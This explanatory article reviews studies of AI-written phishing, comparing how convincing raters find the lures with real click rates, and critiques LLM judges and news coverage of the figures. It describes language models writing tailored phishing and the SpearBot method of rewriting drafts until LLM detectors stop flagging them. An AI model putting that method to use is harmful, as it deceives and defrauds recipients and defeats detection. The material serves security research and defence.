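# AI-written phishing: how convincing it is judged to be and how often real targets click

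## What is the difference between a convincing phishing message and a successful one?

Phishing is fraud in which someone sends an email, text or chat message under a false identity to make the recipient click a link, reply, pay or reveal something such as a password. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists several official definitions, and most of them describe a sender who poses as a trustworthy party to get sensitive information. The message, including its story and apparent sender, is the lure. In generic phishing, the sender uses the same lure for many people. In spear phishing, the sender tailors it to one recipient, typically by working that person's name, job or colleagues into the story.

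Generic phishing used to take little effort but was often clumsy, while spear phishing took research and writing time for every target. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, change both. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) notes that typos and poor language traditionally marked many phishing emails, and that a model can remove them. Models also make tailoring faster and less expensive. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from an email address, searches the web for its owner and writes a personal lure for about $0.03. A senior researcher who did the same job by hand, at seven minutes per target, spent 11 hours and 40 minutes on 100 emails. At that pace, the system's 3,310 targets would have taken nearly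 ten working weeks. Automated research is also fairly reliable. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that produced accurate profiles of its targets in 88% of cases.

Better and cheaper lures do not necessarily catch more people, and researchers have tried to test whether they do in two ways. Some show messages to raters, who judge them as study material. Others run live-target studies, in which lures arrive in people's own inboxes or on their phones and the researchers record what those people do.

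### What raters judge

The simplest measure is the convincingness rating, a score for how believable a message looks. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had 180 working adults in the United States rate AI-written phishing emails from 0 to 100.

Ratings of how likely a message is to be a scam need a baseline, because honest mail can look suspicious too. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) included harmless emails from the archive of the energy company Enron in their survey. Two groups of participants gave these emails average scores of 3.11 and 2.83 on a five-point scale of suspiciousness. A phishing email that scores 3 in such a survey looks about as suspicious as ordinary business correspondence.

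In a sorting task, raters label each message as real or fake. The important measure is how well they tell the two apart. The share of phishing they catch can be misleading, because a rater who labels everything fake catches all the phishing but also mislabels every real message.

A stated click is a rater's answer that they would open the link, not an actual click. Francia and colleagues offered four choices (open the link, investigate, delete, report) but no option to ignore the message, which is easy to do in a real inbox. Stated clicks and convincingness can differ even within one survey. The average email scored 60 out of 100 for convincingness, but participants chose to open the link in only 37% of their answers.

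An expert can score a phishing email's difficulty without a panel. The best-known method is the Phish Scale, which *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains for people who run phishing training. The trainer first counts the cues in the email, using a list of 23 that includes misspellings, generic greetings and link text that hides the true address. Every instance counts, so three spelling errors and two grammatical ones make five. The trainer then scores premise alignment, or how well the story fits the recipients' work and expectations. An email with few cues and a close fit is hard to detect. Because the fit depends on the audience, the same email can be hard to detect in one office and easy in another.

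The newest kind of rater is the LLM judge, a large language model that scores or labels messages. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had 17,916 generated emails, far too many for people to read, so they used three models as judges. The models answered yes or no on eight qualities, such as persuasiveness and a credible sender, and the majority decided. No model judged its own emails, and two people checked a sample of 150 to see whether the models agreed with careful human readers. The researchers sent none of the emails, so they could not measure whether anyone would click.

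### From delivery to loss

A real phishing email can fail at any of several stages, the first of which is delivery. At the university where Bethany and colleagues ran their study, automatic filters caught 18,693 phishing attempts in 60 days and missed 934, or about 5%. Studies with live targets often remove this obstacle, as both Bethany's team and Czybik's did by arranging for their lures to pass the filters.

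Next the target has to open the email, which depends largely on the sender's name and the subject line. Then the target has to click the link. The click rate is the number of targets whose link was opened, divided by the number of emails either sent or delivered. It can include links opened by security software. After the click, a web page asks for a password or other details, which the target may or may not submit. Finally, the attacker has to turn those details into money or access.

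In a study of 9,129 university employees by Bethany and colleagues, 50.3% opened the phishing email, 11.5% clicked the link and 5.1% entered data. Emails with higher open rates did not always have higher click rates. Among the lures that a human professional had written, 54.7% of recipients opened a fake job offer and 4.5% clicked, while 36.1% opened a notice about solar eclipse glasses and 6.7% clicked. The share of clickers who went on to enter data also varied. It was about half when the email seemed to come from their own supervisor and less than a quarter for the job offer.

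Exercises like this one stop before any harm, so evidence about the last stage has to come from real crime. For *Sunrise to Sunset* (2020), Oest, Zhang and colleagues worked with a large financial company to track visits to fraudulent web pages between October 2018 and September 2019. At least 7.42% of the visitors gave up their credentials and later suffered a fraudulent transaction. That percentage counts only people who had already reached the page, so it is not directly comparable to a click rate, and it comes from mass phishing before the current language models. Losses also depended on how fast other people reacted, which has little to do with the wording of the lure. On average, nine hours passed between the first victim's visit and detection of the attack, and another seven before browser warnings reached their peak.

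Reporting is a separate outcome from clicking, since a target can report an email without clicking, click and then report it, or do neither. An early report may let the security team remove the lure from other inboxes. *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks* (Distler, 2023) describes a field experiment with deceptive emails in which the participants who fell for the lure told nobody. An organisation with a low click rate and no reports can therefore be worse informed than one with a higher click rate and many reports.

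### One score, two outcomes

Suppose a panel reads an email about a change to an expenses system and rates its convincingness at 80 out of 100 on average. An attacker sends it to 1,000 people at each of two companies. Company A uses that system and this month's claims are due, while Company B uses a different system. The figures for both companies are invented. The last column scales the real results of Bethany and colleagues to 1,000 recipients, to check that Company A's figures are plausible.

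| | Company A (invented) | Company B (invented) | Bethany and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's score | 80 | 80 | – |
| Sent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Delivered | 950 | 950 | – |
| Opened | 520 | 400 | 503 |
| Clicked | 130 | 12 | 115 |
| Details submitted | 60 | 3 | 51 |
| Money or access lost | 5 | 0 | – |
| Reported | 30 | 140 | – |

The panel's score is 80 in both companies, and none of the later figures can be worked out from it. Company A has more than ten times as many clicks as Company B because its employees were expecting to hear about expenses. If Company A also required a physical security key at login, its losses might fall from five to zero while every earlier figure stayed the same.

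An average rating of 80 out of 100 also does not mean that 80% of people believed the email. The average is 80 if all fifty raters choose 80, but also if forty choose 100 and ten choose 0.

A score like this could still be useful for ranking. If emails that score 80 regularly drew more clicks than emails that score 40 in the same company, a security team could use the panel's scores to judge which of two emails would probably draw more clicks, even though the scores couldn't supply the click rate. But anyone who claims that ratings predict clicks has to specify what is being ranked.

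### Kinds of message, single messages and persons

Ratings of how convincing phishing messages are might predict clicks at three levels. They might predict which kinds of message get more clicks, so that if raters find AI-written lures more convincing than human-written ones, the AI-written lures also get more clicks. They might predict clicks on single messages, so that the highest-rated email in a batch gets the most. They might also predict which people click, with those who find phishing convincing being the ones who click on it. Predicting clicks at one level does not guarantee predicting them at another, as four invented emails show.

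| Email | Panel's score | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written, first | 90 | 6% |
| AI-written, second | 60 | 18% |
| Human-written, first | 80 | 4% |
| Human-written, second | 50 | 12% |

The AI-written emails average 75 points and a 12% click rate, compared with 65 points and 8% for the human-written ones. The panel is right about which kind does better but badly wrong about individual emails, since the two it scored highest drew the fewest clicks. A trainer who relied on the panel's scores to find the most dangerous email would pick one that fooled 6% of targets instead of the one that fooled 18%.

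In the study by Bethany and colleagues, the choice of story affected click rates far more than whether AI or a human wrote the message. 12.2% of recipients clicked on AI-written lures and 10.9% on human-written ones, while click rates ranged from under 5% for the job offer to over 21% for the supervisor's request, regardless of who wrote them. Even a rating that perfectly separated AI writing from human writing would have explained almost none of the variation between stories.

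Suppose a better panel's average scores rank the four emails in the same order as their click rates. Two members, Ana and Ben, agree on the order, but Ana scores every email 20 points lower than Ben does. At work, Ana answers email on her phone between meetings, and she clicks on three of the four lures while Ben clicks on one. The panel's averages correctly predict which emails get more clicks, but judging by Ana's and Ben's individual scores, we would wrongly expect Ben to click more often. Researchers can compare emails by having one group rate them and another receive them, but they can discover a mismatch like this one only by collecting ratings and clicks from the same people.

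### Why a rater is not a target

People who rate how convincing a phishing message is know they have something to judge, and they are usually not the people it was written for. These are the main problems with every such rating, and using more raters or a finer scale does not help with either.

In an experiment by Parsons, McCormac and colleagues, *The design of phishing studies* (2015), 117 people role-played telling phishing from genuine emails. Only half were told that the study was about phishing, and they did significantly better. Hiding the purpose may not be enough. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) points out that participants told to examine emails one by one are likely to concentrate, whereas phishing usually catches people off guard. The study therefore added a second experiment, which used real deception and asked for consent afterwards.

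Raters who know about the test should be warier than real targets, but a rater who is not the intended recipient can find a message either more or less convincing than the target would. One participant in the study by Francia and colleagues rejected an email about lesson plans because he or she did not write any, a flaw that a stranger would have missed. In the study by Bethany and colleagues, the lure was more convincing to some employees who entered data because they had discussed professional development with their supervisor earlier that day, before an email on that subject arrived. This evidence is anecdotal, since only 34 of the 463 people who had entered data answered the questionnaire, but it agrees with Distler's field experiment, in which insecure behaviour was associated with time pressure and with requests that matched the recipient's expectations.

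The problem is worse in the survey by Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, because the researchers removed links and personal identifiers from the screenshots they showed participants. The participants therefore rated spear phishing without some of its tailoring. The researchers describe their result as plausibility to a neutral recipient, not as a measure of success against real targets.

Francia and colleagues had participants rate emails written specifically for them. Each email was generated from the participant's own workplace details, which at the highest level of tailoring included a real coworker's first name and a shared project. But participants had already learned from the consent page that the study involved simulated phishing, so the researchers say their survey cannot estimate real click rates. Targets in live studies are sometimes warned too. The university where Czybik and colleagues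 worked required a briefing, so its employees learned a week before the first phishing email that an exercise was coming, though not on which day or in which email.

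## How convincing do people find AI-written phishing messages?

People who rate AI-written phishing tend to find it fairly convincing, and more so when it contains accurate details about their work. In one survey, respondents found it far less suspicious than real phishing emails from an archive. But AI-written text messages did only slightly better than those by students who had 15 minutes to write a few, and the difference may have been due to chance.

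### The effect of workplace details

The survey by Francia and colleagues measured how much more convincing tailoring makes AI-written phishing emails. The 180 participants, who came from the paid research platform Prolific, entered details about themselves and their work. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then wrote eight emails for each of them, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants rated their emails in random order. Four emails failed to generate, which left 1,436 ratings.

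| Level | Details that GPT-4o received | Average convincingness | Stated clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| 2 | Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| 3 | Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| 4 | Also coworker and shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |
| All | | 60.2 | 36.9% |

Eight ratings from one person are not eight independent pieces of evidence, since a trusting participant will probably give all eight emails high scores. The researchers therefore used a mixed model, a statistical method that gives every participant a personal baseline and estimates how far each level moves people away from it:

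rating = average at Level 1 + participant's own tendency + effect of the level + unexplained variation

According to this model, Level 4 emails scored 7.6 points higher than Level 1 emails, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.1 to 11.1 points. Level 3 emails scored 4.1 points higher than Level 1, and Level 2 emails scored 2.9 points higher, which could be chance. For stated clicks, only Level 4 was clearly different from Level 1.

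These gains are modest. The standard deviation of the ratings was about 30 points, roughly four times the gap between the top and bottom levels, so many barely tailored emails were rated higher than fully tailored ones. One participant gave 100 points to an email whose only personal detail was the employer's name. GPT-4o also chose each email's story, tone and sender, so the results show the effect of giving the model more information, which is slightly different from the effect of adding a coworker's name to an otherwise identical email.

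Tailoring also affected what people said they would do instead of clicking. At every level, about half of those who rejected the link wanted to investigate. But the share who would report the email fell from 37% at Level 1 to 28% at Level 4, while the share who would just delete it rose from 14% to 20%. If employees behave like this at work, security teams will get fewer warnings about the most tailored emails.

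About 93% of the participants were somewhat or very confident that they could detect phishing. The researchers found no reliable link between participants' ratings and their confidence, age, gender or earlier experience of phishing, though the survey may have been too small to reveal modest differences.

The survey included no human-written phishing or genuine emails for comparison, so it is hard to say whether an average of 60 points is high. The ratings show that people find AI-written phishing more convincing when the AI has more to work with, but not whether they find it more convincing than phishing written by humans.

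### "2.3 times more likely to be clicked on"

News reports seem to have distorted the survey. The Utah news outlet KSL reported that messages mentioning a coworker are "2.3 times more likely to be clicked on" than messages from a generic organisation. It attributed the figure to Brigham Young University, where the researchers work. In Italy, Libero's *Essere umano o IA* repeated the figure explicitly as a probability.

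The emails in the survey had no working links, so nobody actually clicked. The chance that a respondent said they would click rose from 31.9% at Level 1 to 43.0% at Level 4, or 1.35 times as high, not 2.3 times.

The number appears to be an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. At Level 1, participants chose to open the link in about 115 emails and something else in 245, so the odds were 115/245, or 0.469. At Level 4, the odds were 154/204, or 0.755. The odds ratio is therefore 0.755/0.469, or 1.61. That is already larger than 1.35, the ratio of the two percentages, because odds grow faster than percentages unless the event is rare.

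Francia and colleagues report an odds ratio of 2.29, with a confidence interval from 1.52 to 3.43. It is higher than 1.61 because their mixed model estimates how the odds change for an individual participant, not for the group as a whole. Suppose that half the participants are cautious and would open 5% of the links at Level 1, while the other half are trusting and would open 60%. Multiplying everyone's odds by 2.29 has this effect:

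| | Cautious half | Trusting half | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 5% | 60% | 32.5% |
| Level 4 | 10.8% | 77.5% | 44.1% |
| Odds ratio | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1.64 |

The two halves are invented, but the totals are close to the real ones. Each person's odds more than double, yet the overall rate at which people say they would click rises by only about a third. The odds ratio of 2.29 is correct, but it does not measure how many more people would click.

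The mention of a coworker is also misleading, because Level 4 emails differed from Level 1 emails by a name, a job title, responsibilities and a project as well as a coworker. When the researchers compared emails by apparent sender, participants said they would open the link in 47.3% of those in which a named person mentioned their coworker, compared with 31.0% of those from a department or organisation. But all 300 of the coworker emails were at Level 4, and GPT-4o chose the senders, so the coworker's name may not explain the difference.

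### AI against student authors

Several figures in the same news reports come from an older study by an overlapping team. *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared text messages by GPT-4 with messages by 99 students who had practised writing phishing in class. Volunteers supplied details about their job, their hobbies and a recent social media post. The students had 15 minutes to write up to four messages, each for a different volunteer, and earned extra credit. GPT-4 received the same instructions. The researchers, who included two cybersecurity professors, then discarded human messages that were incomplete or obviously poor.

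In interviews about a month later, 25 of the volunteers each received 12 messages on paper, six written by GPT-4 and six by students. They ranked the messages by how likely each was to make them click, then placed a marker between those they would click on and those they wouldn't. By this measure, they would click on 42 of the 150 GPT-4 messages (28.0%) and 32 of the 150 student messages (21.3%).

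Participants read the messages on printed sheets and nobody observed a click, although the Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) reports that the students sent the messages to them and describes these percentages as how often the messages "fooled people". The difference between AI and humans amounts to ten messages. The confidence interval runs from a human lead of 2.9 percentage points to an AI lead of 16.3, and the average ranks were almost the same, 6.41 for AI and 6.58 for humans, where 1 is the most convincing. The study therefore cannot show that AI was better, or that the two were equally good. The researchers estimate that they would have needed about 100 participants to detect a difference of this size reliably.

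KSL and the Daily Herald also report that AI matched or outperformed humans about 80% of the time. This figure probably comes from a Bayesian analysis in the 2024 version of the paper. The researchers first assumed that the difference was probably small, then updated that assumption with the data. They calculated an 80.3% probability that AI messages had higher odds of a stated click than human-written ones, which is very different from AI matching or beating humans in 80% of cases. The probability that AI's odds were more than 50% higher was only about 20%.

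The other widely reported figure, that people could tell whether AI or a human had written a message only 52% of the time, is accurate. Participants labelled 156 of the 300 messages correctly, and guessing would have produced about 150. But they weren't judging whether the messages were scams, and someone who can't tell who wrote a message may still recognise it as a scam.

The AI messages had a recognisable style. Two-thirds of them contained emojis, compared with 2% of the students' messages, and the AI messages were about 40% longer. Participants noticed the emojis but disagreed about what they meant. Two thought they pointed to AI, while three associated them with humans, partly because they weren't sure AI could use them. A computer classifier separated the two sets with about 89% accuracy even after the researchers had evened out emojis, links and length, so the texts were distinguishable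 and the participants' guesses failed because they didn't know how to tell them apart.

Some differences between the two sets of messages may have affected the contest, though it is hard to know which side they hurt more. Most student authors (71%) had typed a placeholder such as "[URL]" instead of a web address, and the researchers replaced these with shortened links, which ten of the 25 participants said they distrusted. GPT-4 left a placeholder in only one message, though it sometimes invented shortened links. But all six participants who discussed emojis as a matter of style said that emojis made a message less credible, which would have hurt GPT-4.

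The subject of the message mattered more than its author. Participants placed 38% of the job-related messages above their marker, compared with 19% of those about hobbies and 17% of those about social media posts. Bethany and colleagues found that real targets' clicks also depended much more on a message's story than on whether AI had written it.

### Wrong details and the wrong channel

Both studies also asked people to explain their judgements. Francia and colleagues collected 701 usable comments on the emails that participants had rated highest and lowest, then counted how often each topic came up as a reason to believe or suspect an email.

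| Subject | Made the email convincing | Made it suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Personal relevance | 220 | 109 |
| Style | 152 | 174 |
| Requested action | 38 | 123 |
| Sender | 61 | 84 |
| Benefit or reward | 72 | 23 |
| Urgency | 43 | 39 |
| Channel | 4 | 58 |

These counts reflect what people noticed and could put into words. They don't measure how strongly each feature affected the ratings, but they help explain why more detail brought such a modest gain. A third of the comments on personal relevance were complaints. Specific details can be wrong for the recipient, a risk that generic messages avoid. One participant received an email that referred to an events coordination team they didn't have. In the text-message study, one participant rejected a message because "there's no Mike at work", and another found an offer about dancing strange because they no longer danced.

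Participants were suspicious of messages that came through an unexpected channel. They expected documents to appear in Microsoft Teams, urgent news to come by phone and invitations to coffee to come by text, so an email about any of these looked wrong however well it was written. Several participants in the study by Francia, Taylor and colleagues also distrusted text messages, saying that their employer would never text them or that workplace training had taught them to expect official messages by email. A language model given someone's job title and current project still has no information about how colleagues normally contact that person.

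The same feature could persuade one person and alarm another. A 48-hour deadline got one participant thinking, while another asked why there was any pressure. In the text-message study, two participants said urgency would make them click and six said it would put them off. Rewards mostly made messages more persuasive in the email survey, where they included a $100 gift card, but participants in the text-message study distinguished plausible rewards from ones that seemed too good to be true.

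### AI against archived phishing

In a survey by Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, people found AI-written phishing emails much less suspicious than archived phishing emails. The survey randomly split 70 people from Prolific into two groups. People in one group each saw three AI-written emails, which drew on the public Instagram posts of people who weren't in the survey. People in the other group each saw three phishing emails from the archive of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, which collects reports of real attacks. Everyone also saw two harmless emails. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average suspicion rating was 2.75 for the AI-written emails and 4.44 for the archived phishing, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

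Help Net Security's *Public Instagram posts provide raw material for AI phishing campaigns* reported that people sometimes found the AI-written phishing less suspicious than legitimate emails. This was also true on average within the group that rated the AI-written phishing, which gave the harmless emails a suspicion score of 3.11. But the other group gave the same harmless emails 2.83, almost the same as the AI-written phishing's score. The researchers' significance test shows that people had more trouble telling AI-written phishing from harmless mail than telling archived phishing from harmless mail. It does not show that the AI-written emails looked safer than the harmless ones.

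The raters also did not know the people the AI was writing to, which matters because most of the details in the emails were fictional. A typical profile contained eight or nine names, such as those of people, organisations and places. The emails contained between 17 and 50, and only one or two details came from the target's own posts. An invented friend or club makes an email look personal to a stranger, but the target may react like the participant who had no colleague called Mike.

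Emails that raters considered more personal got lower suspicion ratings, with a correlation of −0.49. Raters were least suspicious of emails that posed as a trusted contact or followed up on something the target had recently done, and more suspicious of threats, romantic approaches and offers of a reward in exchange for information. But they judged how personal an email seemed without being able to check whether its details were true, so the AI-written emails probably looked better to them than they would to their targets.

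The archived emails were also a weak basis for comparison. The researchers had used language models to pick out spear phishing from the archive, but models scored only 8.6% of the selected emails as personalised, compared with at least 75% of the emails from each AI system. The survey therefore compared mostly tailored AI-written emails with mostly untailored archived ones. An archive of reported phishing may also lack the most convincing examples, since people can only report the emails they recognise as phishing.

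In the live trial by Heiding and colleagues, 12% of targets clicked on ordinary scam emails and 54% clicked on emails by human experts, so the choice of human-written emails to compare with AI matters a great deal. An AI system could get far more clicks than the scam emails and still get far fewer than the experts. The students in the text-message study probably fall somewhere in between, since they had some training and wrote for a particular person but had little time and no professional experience. A fairer test of the Instagram emails would give a skilled human writer the same posts and ask the people who posted them to rate both versions.

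GPT-4 also performed below its best against the students because its prompt was short and simple. All the models in these studies, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are much less capable than those available in late 2026. Newer models might do better, although they would still need information about who works with whom and how those people communicate.

### When raters know that the messages are fake

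Francia and colleagues told participants beforehand that the emails were simulated phishing. Nobody has a reason to open a link they know to be phishing, so participants who said they would click must have been guessing how they would act if they didn't know. Those guesses could be wrong, because people may overestimate their own caution or say they would click on an email that they would never get round to reading.

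The researchers argue that their survey is suitable for comparing levels of detail because every participant rated all four levels under the same conditions. If the warning lowers every score by ten points, the differences between levels stay the same. That is reasonable, but the warning may not affect all levels equally. In a real inbox, a coworker's name and a current project are evidence that the sender is an insider, but survey participants had typed both into a form earlier and knew how they got into the email. The survey could therefore underestimate the effect of detail.

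The survey may also overestimate the effect. Participants supplied their own details, which were presumably correct and up to date, whereas an attacker who searches the web will get some of them wrong. People asked to score how convincing an email is may also reward it for using the details cleverly. The survey cannot show which of these errors is larger. But the warning does not seem to explain the direction of the effect, because Czybik and colleagues found that tailored AI-written emails had almost three times the click rate of generic ones among real targets.

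In the text-message study, participants knew they would evaluate messages written for them, but the researchers did not explicitly tell them that the messages were phishing until they had finished sorting. The researchers also waited until then to mention AI, so prejudice against AI could not have affected the order. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues did not mention AI either, but they told participants they would rate how suspicious the emails were and asked for a rating after each one, which itself hinted that something might be wrong.

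This may partly explain why harmless emails scored around 3 out of 5. They were old Enron emails, written by people the participants had never met about matters they had never worked on. To someone looking for fraud, a cheerful invitation can easily seem more innocent than a stranger's old office memo. Much of the genuine mail in a real inbox comes from people the recipient knows, so it would probably look far less suspicious than the Enron emails did in the survey.

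## What does a language model's score of a phishing message measure?

A language model's score of a phishing message measures how well the message fits a description that researchers wrote, as that model applies it. These scores can match the labels of careful human readers very closely. But those readers are not targets either, so a model that agrees with them may still be wrong about which messages get clicks.

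### How researchers set up a judge

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, who generated phishing emails from public Instagram posts, began with a codebook, a list of definitions that coders use to decide whether an email has each of eight qualities. They chose these qualities because earlier papers had linked them to successful phishing. An email counts as persuasive if its arguments would make a typical reader more likely to comply, and as personalised if it contains several personal details about the target. The sender counts as credible if the email gives details such as a name or branding.

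The panel of judges was usually GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and LLaMA 3.3 replaced any judge that had written the email. The judges also received the target's posts, so they could check whether a place named in the email appeared there.

| Emails | Persuasive | Credible sender | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.7% | 87.7% | 92.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98.6% | 77.8% | 87.5% |
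| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.5% | 79.9% | 89.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.3% | 59.4% | 85.2% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 78.5% | 57.3% | 75.3% |
| Archived phishing | 32.7% | 15.4% | 8.6% |
| Harmless Enron emails | about 55% | about 65% | about 28% |

As the bottom row shows, harmless office emails were labeled persuasive more often than real phishing, because a colleague who gives a good reason for a request also meets the definition. The label describes how persuasively a message is written, and a harmless message can be persuasive. The paper also lists "success rates" of 60% to 94% for the five models, but the researchers sent no emails, so these figures can't measure success against people.

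### What the human coders checked

The two people who checked 150 of the AI-written emails agreed on eight labels for each, or 1,200 in total. The judges matched 1,173 of these labels (97.75%). They got the other 27 wrong, answering yes 14 times and no 13 times.

This is good agreement, though less impressive than it looks. About 90% of the judges' labels for AI-written emails were yes (counting the five models equally), so a judge that always answered yes would have matched roughly 90% of the coders' labels. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

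kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If coders and judges each label 90% of cases "yes", they would agree by chance in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Observed agreement of 97.75% then gives a kappa of (0.9775 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.88, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges applied the codebook much as the coders did.

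It is less clear whether the judges can recognise an unpersuasive email, because the researchers pooled all eight qualities and give no separate figure for persuasiveness. The judges' overall rates suggest that only about nine of the 150 emails were unpersuasive. The judges could have called all nine persuasive and still reached 97.75%, since across the eight qualities they made 14 errors in which they marked a missing quality as present. This is unlikely, because most disagreements concerned the sender's credibility, but nine emails are too few to settle the question.

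The figure of 32.7% for archived phishing has weaker support, because the researchers report no human check of the persuasiveness labels for archived emails. The check they report covers only the models' labels of whether each email was spear phishing, which narrowed 6,000 reported emails to 3,937. Two people checked 200 of those labels. They agreed with each other almost perfectly (kappa 0.95), and the models matched their joint verdict in 99% of cases.

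The gap between AI-written and archived emails is 46 to 67 percentage points, too large to be explained by a few stray errors, but a bias shared by all the judges could explain part of it. The judges rated the writing as natural in only 51% of the archived emails and in practically all the AI-written ones, so their persuasiveness scores may reflect fluency. Excluding each model from judging its own emails doesn't remove this bias if every model scores the others' prose too favorably. The researchers also extracted only the subject line and body text from the archived emails, which may have removed the logos and layout that make a fake bank notice look real.

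Even if a language model agreed perfectly with the coders, that would not show that its scores predict clicks, because the coders were not the targets. If the coders overrate emails that mention a target's hobby, a model that matches them will overrate those emails too.

An email that a model easily recognises as phishing may still fool many people. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier version of the study by Heiding and colleagues, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and no genuine ones. Yet in the live trial, 54% of the people sent fully AI-written emails clicked. The 363 emails were a larger collection than those sent in the trial, so the two percentages can't be compared email by email.

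### Why a score near 100% cannot rank messages

GPT-4 wrote 2,634 of the Instagram-based emails, and the judges labeled all but about eight persuasive. Among those, an email that would fool 2% of its targets would have the same label as one that would fool 30%, so a security team using these labels to find the ten most dangerous emails would have to pick at random.

The scores are also of little use for ranking the best models, because GPT-4's lead over Claude is 1.1 points and the judges' pooled error rate was 2.25%. The researchers also told the models to write nothing if they could not produce a persuasive email. From the same 200 Instagram profiles, Gemini produced 1,423 emails and Gemma 5,045. Their similar percentages therefore cover only the emails left after very different amounts of screening, and are weak evidence of how often each model can write a persuasive email on demand.

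OpenAI describes a similar problem in the system card for GPT-5, a document about the model's safety tests. The company's recent models score almost perfectly on a standard test of refusing forbidden requests, so the test is no longer useful for detecting small improvements.

A finer scale would break the ties, but the resulting order might depend on how researchers word the question. In *SpearBot*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 check their AI-written emails for phishing using three different sets of instructions. It flagged 45% with instructions that included four example emails, 22% with instructions to reason step by step, and 21.3% with instructions taken from a specialised phishing detector. The instructions also changed how the types of email ranked. Emails that asked people to confirm personal details were flagged most often with the examples, but were among the least often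 flagged with step-by-step reasoning.

Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, found a similar dependence in 220,000 evaluations covering 11 models and ten kinds of instructions. A single model missed under 1% of phishing with some instructions and more with others. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what instructions the model was given.

### When the judge helps to write the email

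SpearBot used language models as critics during drafting. GPT-4 drafted emails to 100 invented people, and three models classified each draft as phishing or not and gave reasons. If any of them flagged the draft as phishing, GPT-4 received the reasons and rewrote the email. This continued until none of them flagged it, up to a limit of ten rounds. Only 11% of the emails passed in one round.

Qi and colleagues then tested the emails with GPT-4 as a detector, using the instructions with four examples. It flagged 70.3% of emails written without critics, 59.4% of those written with one critic and 45% of those written with all three. The critics made the emails harder to detect, even with different instructions. But GPT-4 was also one of the three critics, so as a detector it flagged almost half of the emails it had approved as a critic.

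Three graduate students with a background in cybersecurity reviewed 100 of SpearBot's emails and identified 93%, 89% and 95% as phishing. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the emails work as phishing, but it also means that informed readers could recognize them. In a separate survey, 20 people with similar training, who did not know the purpose of the research, rated emails from 0 (very dangerous) to 4 (very safe). SpearBot's emails averaged 2.2, close to neutral and about the same as legitimate emails, while old scam emails averaged 1.3.

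A language model used as a critic to detect phishing gives better ratings to emails with fewer of the features it treats as warning signs. An email that asked for nothing would get the best possible rating, but it would not deceive any recipients. The researchers told GPT-4 to keep the emails attractive, but the critics assessed only whether they were phishing.

Optimising against a judge weakens its scores as evidence even when the judge is reasonably good. Suppose that each score is the email's real quality plus a random error by the judge. Across all drafts, the errors roughly cancel out. But someone who keeps only the highest-scoring drafts will tend to keep those that the judge overrates. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, then on average:

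real advantage = advantage in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the judge's errors vary as much as the drafts' true quality, a draft that scores 20 points above average is likely to be only about 10 points better than average. Giving the writer the judge's feedback can make this overestimate worse, because the writer can fix whatever the judge objects to, whether or not it matters to a reader. A high score then mainly shows that the drafts were successfully optimised for the judge. Evidence about the quality of the emails has to come from people or from a judge that played no part in writing them.

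### What text statistics reward

Some earlier research used formulas instead of judges. Saha Roy, Thota and colleagues (2023), in *From Chatbots to PhishBots?*, took 2,109 reported phishing emails and had GPT-4 write a prompt to recreate each one. Four models then wrote emails from these prompts, and the researchers compared those emails with the originals.

One of their measures was BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts how many short word sequences in a new text also occur in a reference text. GPT-4 did best with 0.54 out of 1, and Google's Bard did worst with 0.46. A word-for-word copy scores 1, even if it repeats spelling mistakes, while an email that tells the same story better in different words scores lower. The reference emails came from the Anti-Phishing Working Group's archive, whose emails the judges in the Instagram-based study later found persuasive in only 32.7%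 of cases. An AI-written email could therefore score high on BLEU because it resembles emails that an LLM judge would rate poorly.

The researchers also measured perplexity, or how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each word)

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and lower scores are treated as better. GPT-4's emails scored 15, meaning the scoring model was about as uncertain of each word as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely ones. GPT-3.5's emails scored 22. But stock phrases about a suspended account are easier to predict than a coworker's name or a current project, so perplexity can penalise the details that made emails more convincing in the survey by Francia and colleagues. Saha Roy and colleagues concluded that all four models were proficient at writing phishing emails, but their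 statistics measured resemblance and fluency, without recipients or human raters.

### How AI developers score phishing

AI developers need to compare many models quickly, and a live trial can take months, so Meta simulated the victims in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). One language model invented detailed profiles of victims, and another played them in conversation. The model under test tried to talk the victim into doing something harmful, such as opening a malicious attachment. An LLM judge then scored its persuasiveness in 250 conversations per model.

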